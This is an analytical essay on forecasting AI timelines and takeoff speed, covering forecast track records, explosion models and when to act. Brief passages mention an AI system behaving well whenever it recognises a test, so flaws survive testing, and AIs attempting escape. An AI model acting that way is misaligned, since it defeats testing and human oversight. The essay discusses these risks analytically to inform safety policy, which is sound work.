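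### A result the model thought unlikely

Less than three months before the November estimate, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as the forecasters now think it has. This is a reason to trust the model less, but one such miss doesn't discredit it, since a good forecaster who gives a 4% chance to each of twenty-five unrelated events should expect one of them to happen.

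Suppose someone was 80% confident in the August model and gave the other 20% to some alternative on which this much acceleration had a 30% chance. Once they accept that the acceleration has happened, their confidence in the model should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.30} \approx 35\%$$

They might reasonably not accept it yet. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were only 1.3 times its old pace. If AI caused about 80% of that acceleration, it would have contributed a speedup of about 1.2x, and there would be much less for the model to explain.

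A cruder method had given earlier dates. In August, slowing the *AI 2027* scenario to 75% speed put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for this. The group's new forecast, with a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, is closer to the slowed-down scenario than to the August model. Neither date has arrived, so we can't yet tell which method was more accurate.

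### Forecasts that were too slow

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same period.

Nobody can score either survey on these questions yet, but the 2022 and 2023 medians can't both be good estimates. Every year that passes without such machines should by itself push the expected date slightly later. The date instead moved 13 years earlier, so either AI progress was far faster than respondents had expected, or they hadn't thought much about their earlier answers.

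Researchers did much worse on mathematics. Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years before that date. According to Li and colleagues, the institute that offers the prizes had already described another, the Navier–Stokes problem, as apparently settled.

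Forecasts made a year later were better, but still too conservative. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be only about 6% for the first year, which is when it happened. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

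Todd went back over other forecasts in October 2026, including his own. The table combines some of his results with Lifland and Kokotajlo's.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
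| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annual revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified | Respondents to a 2025 survey: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |

Todd says he went wrong largely because AI had begun improving faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued.

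He also finds that AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total economic output, so moving every forecast earlier in response to the benchmark results would have made the economic forecasts wrong.

### The superforecasters' record

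People with excellent records on other subjects have done no better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts to predict events involving AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

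According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models scored significantly higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Perhaps superforecasters did worse because they rely more on how often large changes have happened in the past, which works well in politics but badly when technological progress speeds up.

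Later forecasts from the institute's expert panel also look cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median forecasts for programming tests were low, and only the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, so most of the panel's forecasts will probably prove years too slow.

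### The reversals of November 2026

Several experts publicly changed their minds soon after METR's report appeared. *Defense One*, a news site that covers the military, ran a story by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. That month, Patel and the AI Futures Project's forecasters also moved their predicted dates earlier.

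Tadepalli changed his mind in the opposite direction, taking back much of his endorsement of METR's findings within weeks. Mowshowitz thinks shorter timelines are justified, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

These reversals are evidence that the earlier forecasts were poor, or at least that the forecasters now think so. They are weaker evidence for the new dates, because most of them are responses to the same report.

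### How many forecasts of superintelligence can anyone score?

Very few forecasts of AI progress have come due, and those that have are old. In 1965, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Experts contradicted one another, their predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and the most common forecast was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date that close interests people, but nobody can test the forecast for years, and by then a new forecaster can give a new date.

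The dates people give now are much closer, so some will soon come due. But one result won't say much about who is the better forecaster. Kokotajlo gives a little over 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. If no explosion happens, the odds shift towards Erdil by only about

$$\frac{1-0.2}{1-0.5} = 1.6$$

and if one does happen, they shift towards Kokotajlo by about 2.5. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should end up about 62% confident in Erdil's view or 71% in Kokotajlo's.

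Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check whether its probabilities are reliable. Benchmarks provide many more results, but these aren't independent tests. The same new model can raise the best scores in mathematics, programming and reading, so a generally optimistic forecaster will do well on all of them in a fast year and badly in a slow one.

Benchmark forecasts a year ahead mostly test whether someone can tell if a trend will continue. Takeoff depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as what AI systems doing research without people will achieve and whether their skill will carry over to other fields. People who disagree about these questions can still make the same forecasts for next year.

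Suppose that AI software doubles in quality every 4.5 months at first. That rate might stay constant, or progress might feed on itself slightly, so that each doubling comes a little faster than the last. In the second case, suppose that $\lambda$, the exponent for research effort, exceeds $\beta$, the exponent for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, by 0.10. After a year, quality would have doubled 2.7 times in the first case and 2.9 times in the second. Ordinary measurement errors could easily hide that difference, so a correct forecast for the first year is almost no evidence about which case is right. After five years, the totals would be 13 and 37 doublings, and the second curve would reach infinity five months later.

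Li and colleagues work out how long even an ideal observer would need to tell steady growth from an explosion. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows how often improvements came at the start, and knows how much faster they would arrive if there were an explosion. The number of improvements needed is roughly

$$n \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% risk of error, and $\ell$ measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. If each one makes the software 10% better, the slow explosion above takes about 71 improvements to detect, or nearly three years. In the 17-month explosion based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, the observer needs only about 29, but by then roughly eleven of the seventeen months have gone.

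## What can these forecasts support, and what can they not?

Even a perfect forecast of when superintelligence will arrive wouldn't tell us how it would treat people. Anyone who wants the chance that a superintelligence exists by a certain date and disregards people has to combine two probabilities:

$$P(\text{arrives and disregards people}) = P(\text{arrives}) \times P(\text{disregards people} \mid \text{arrives})$$

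Suppose the chance of arrival is between 20% and 50%, and the chance of disregard is between 5% and 90%. Their product then ranges from 1% to 45%, and most of that spread comes from the chance of disregard. If everyone agreed that the chance of arrival was 35%, the product would still range from about 2% to 32%, whereas agreement on a 30% chance of disregard would narrow it to between 6% and 15%.

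Better data on speed can't narrow the second range. Benchmark scores, revenue and the pace of research describe what AI can do, and a system that cares about people could produce the same figures as one that doesn't. The evidence about goals comes from experiments on training. According to Reed's summary of an interview with Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, all the evidence for AI companies' alignment plans comes from models that are still below human level in important respects.

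A faster takeoff does affect the second factor in one way, by leaving less time to test and correct a system. Suppose each round of testing and correction takes two months and has a 30% chance of removing a dangerous flaw. A twelve-month takeoff leaves time for six rounds, and the flaw has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of surviving them all. A two-month takeoff leaves time for only one round, which raises that chance to 70%.

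A fast takeoff also makes early arrival more likely, so the two dangers tend to occur together. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, the figures might be:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives by the date | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| The flaw survives | 70% | 12% | 41% |
| Both | 42% | 1% | 22% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 14%, which is too low. The example assumes that each round of testing has a fresh chance of finding the flaw. If the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every round may miss the same flaw, and extra months of testing will help much less.

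### Why waiting doesn't sharpen the forecast

The equations for a software explosion give a single date. Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth in those equations with improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies software quality $A$ by $1+h$, and the average wait for the next one is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa A^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the pace and $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Better software shortens the average wait, but any particular wait can be much longer or shorter than the average. Randomness doesn't change whether an explosion happens in this model, since that still depends on whether $\varepsilon$ is above zero. It only changes when.

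The table uses a gap of 0.39 and the same starting pace as before. All times are in months, counted from when AI takes over all AI research.

| Each improvement makes software | 90% range for the explosion | Improvements needed to detect it | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% better | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
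| Twice as good | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as good | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The arrival date is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small improvements, because the long and short waits between them average out. If progress consists of a few large improvements, a single one that comes early or late can move the date by a year. Nobody has measured which of these better describes AI research.

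In this model, the forecast gets no more precise relative to the time left as the explosion approaches, even for someone who knows every parameter exactly. After each improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, with the same relative uncertainty. If each improvement doubles quality, the time left has a 90% chance of falling between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time. At the start, when doubling takes 4.5 months, that means between 10 and 32 months. Once doubling takes one month, it means between 2.1 and 7.1 months. The second range is much narrower in months, but its upper end is still more than three times its lower end. Postponing a decision until the date is clearer therefore narrows the range only as fast as it reduces the time left to act.

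The detection figures assume the same ideal observer as before and a 5% risk of error. If improvements are small, the observer can tell acceleration from steady growth with most of the time still left. If each improvement doubles quality, the observer can tell after nine doublings, when the software is 512 times as good as at the start. By then, people would presumably have noticed that AI had become far more capable, whatever a statistical test showed about whether growth was accelerating.

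Real observers are worse off in some ways. They don't know the starting pace precisely, and Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that this uncertainty would raise the number of improvements needed by about 59%. They also see AI model releases and papers instead of every improvement as it happens. But they can use evidence the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI is doing.

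### An infinite average wait

With a starting growth rate of 0.154 a month, the smooth equation reaches infinity after $6.5/\varepsilon$ months. If $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, it has a 50% chance of being above 0.4, so the median wait is about 16 months.

The average wait, however, is infinite, even though an explosion is certain in every case. Values between 0.08 and 0.8 have 90% of the probability and contribute about 19 months to the average. Values between 0.008 and 0.08 have only 9% of the probability, but the waits are ten times as long, so they contribute about another 19 months. Each successive tenfold range below that adds about 19 more, and there are infinitely many such ranges.

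Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever values of $\varepsilon$ just above zero have some probability density. So a median date can be meaningful even when an average isn't. A forecaster who averages thousands of simulated dates may get a number that depends mainly on a few extreme runs.

They also work out an example from a published estimate that puts $r$ between 0.727 and 2.094 with 90% probability. The chance of an explosion is then 74%. If one happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The overall probability of an explosion within 17.3 months is therefore half of 74%, or 37%.

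### When methods agree

Forecasters often become more confident when several methods give similar dates. How much they should depends on whether the methods would go wrong together. If $n$ methods each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the average of their dates has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If six methods are each typically wrong by 12 months and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 5 months. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 11 months, which is hardly better than using one method.

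The six calculations that Lifland and colleagues published in November are probably closer to the second case, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures. The methods in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were somewhat more varied. The revenue method is the most independent of these, because what customers pay doesn't depend on researchers' guesses about their own speed. But the same few people chose how to turn each quantity into a date.

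Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the general shift towards earlier dates because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. They would like separate teams to build competing models with different assumptions, and others to look for ways the leading models fail.

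Their own RAND study also has a possible source of shared error, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text. The researchers directed the work, checked and revised it, and removed false citations and overconfident claims. They saw no sign that the models' mistakes favoured one conclusion. But the study relied on these companies' models even though it recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

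Missing evidence makes shared errors harder to find. Because of Anthropic's redactions, other forecasters have to rely on METR's conclusion without being able to check it. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies own the best data on AI's role in research, such as records of code changes, and have an incentive to emphasise that role.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Anyone who took the score as independent evidence was relying on OpenAI more than they realised.

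### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, unlike a weather forecast. Investors who expect superintelligence soon may pay for more chips, and governments that expect it may regulate sooner. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The chip industry adopted it as a plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up that pace.

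A toy example shows the difficulty for an honest forecaster. Suppose that publishing a forecast of $x$ attracts investment, so that the true chance of superintelligence by some date becomes

$$20\% + \tfrac{1}{2}x$$

Publishing 20% makes the true chance 30%, and publishing 30% makes it 35%. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate. Now suppose that forecasts mainly alarm governments, and the true chance is $60\% - \tfrac{1}{2}x$. Publishing 60% cuts the true chance to 30%, and the only accurate forecast is again 40%. To find it, the forecaster has to know how readers will react as well as how AI works.

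Warnings are particularly hard to grade. If governments stop development because of a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, it won't arrive that year, and the forecast will look wrong even if it would otherwise have been right.

### Should forecasts keep moving the same way?

Many people moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and he has a principle of probability on his side. A forecaster who knows that next month's news will raise their estimate should raise it now. If someone gives a milestone a 40% chance, and half the time expects news that would raise this to 60%, then the other half of the time the news must lower it to 20%:

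$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

The principle concerns what a forecaster can expect in advance, so a run of moves in one direction doesn't prove bias. The size of the moves matters as well as their number. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance might have a one in ten chance of seeing a breakthrough that raises the estimate to 55%, and otherwise lower it to 5%. The expected change is zero, even though the estimate falls slightly nine times out of ten.

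Forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions, some later and some earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave later dates for takeoff after grading their own scenario. Mowshowitz collected reactions to METR's report and found many sceptics, as well as people who had shortened their timelines.

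When forecasts keep moving in one direction, some of that movement may simply correct an old mistake. People who discover that their forecasts have been too slow, as Todd did, should move their dates earlier, but they should make the whole correction at once. If they expect to keep revising the dates in the same direction, they haven't yet corrected them fully.

One way to test Tadepalli's complaint is to check whether the same people changed their forecast dates at all when evidence pointed the other way. For example, one could check their response to the OpenAI survey of 18 November, which implied a much smaller speedup than Anthropic's staff had reported.

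### What the forecasts rule out

The forecasts still have some use despite these weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues rate various signals by how consistent and independent they are. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and investment and to the general shift towards earlier dates, but low ratings to predictions of a specific year. The highly rated signals are strong enough that no one can confidently dismiss the forecasts.

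The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 if nobody slows down. A reader who puts that chance below 1% under the same condition must think the group's lowest figure has less than a 3% chance of being about right, since 3% of 35% is just over 1%. It is hard to be that sure when even Ege Erdil, a sceptic, gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029.

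This argument could be abused, because anyone can publish a large number and demand that others give it some weight. The AI Futures Project's figure deserves some weight because there is now direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The same reasoning counts against people who are sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, because they would have to be nearly certain that Tadepalli, Erdil and most of the expert panel are wrong.

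In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise reject claims to know that smarter-than-human AI is imminent, or that it is incalculably far off. They add that people may not know the date until it is too late to act.

### When to act

In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to show that several fundamental debates remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

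He is right that people often have to act before they know the answer. But uncertainty alone doesn't show which action to take. If a measure costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above

$$\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the loss is 1,000 units. A team that tests AI systems costs 5 units, so it is worth having if the probability is above 0.5%. A long pause costs 100, so it is worth having above 10%. If the probability lies somewhere between 1% and 45%, as in the first calculation, everyone should want the testing team, but they can reasonably disagree about the pause. Most of their disagreement will be about the system's goals, not its arrival date. (If a measure works only half the time, the threshold doubles.)

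Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this kind of reasoning to justify almost any precaution, because a large enough $L$ makes the threshold tiny. The downsides of acting too early are also easy to miss. Regulations may favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

Some decisions can wait for evidence if people choose in advance what evidence to wait for. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They would tie different policies to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what a system can do before its release. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses, though governments would need to set up the programmes years earlier.

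These signs aren't meant to trigger policy changes automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI crosses it.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there may never be an unmistakable alarm. When an AI tries a little harder to escape than the last one did, people may treat it as nothing new. Developers also have an incentive to play down worrying signs. An agreement to meet and reconsider could fail for these reasons, so it would help to agree in advance on who has to respond to a sign and by when, even if the response itself is left to judgement at the time.

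Li and colleagues' model suggests tying such deadlines to the pace of progress instead of the calendar. Suppose a response takes twelve months to prepare, and people want a 95% chance of having it ready before the explosion. If each improvement doubles quality, they have to begin while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The model starts when AI has taken over all AI research, with an average doubling time of 4.5 months, so they would have to begin before that point. If they waited until then, there would be a 14% chance that the explosion came before the response was ready.

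### Comparing policies

A government that learns there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030 still doesn't know what to do. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how that chance would change under different policies. Suppose one forecaster thinks a licensing law would cut it from 50% to 40%, and another thinks the law would cut it from 20% to 16%. They disagree about how likely superintelligence is by 2030, but both expect the law to reduce the chance by a fifth. If both of a forecaster's estimates are off by the same proportion, the estimated reduction is still a fifth.

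A forecast used to judge a policy has to estimate what the policy would cause. Governments may be most likely to pause AI development after alarming progress, when superintelligence is already close. A forecaster could then correctly give a higher chance of superintelligence by 2030 in worlds with a pause than in worlds without one, even if every pause delayed it. Reading those figures as evidence against pausing would be a bad mistake.

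Forecasters can also use models to compare policies that nobody has tried. Li and colleagues ask what would happen if AI companies moved a growing share of their AI researchers from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety. With exponents taken from Chan and colleagues, moving 47% of the researchers by the time software was ten times as good, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as good, would turn the explosion into steady exponential growth. Moving a fixed share would only delay the explosion.

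They then consider a race between capabilities and oversight, meaning people's ability to align, monitor and control AI. If a fixed share of the AI researchers works on oversight, that share affects the dates, but which side pulls ahead in the long run usually depends on how quickly each kind of research gets harder and how much it benefits from extra labour. In one of their examples, companies move nearly all their AI researchers away from capabilities and prevent the explosion, but oversight keeps falling further behind. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research gets harder or how much it benefits from extra labour. Without those measurements, a forecast that a policy would slow AI down doesn't show that it would give people more control.
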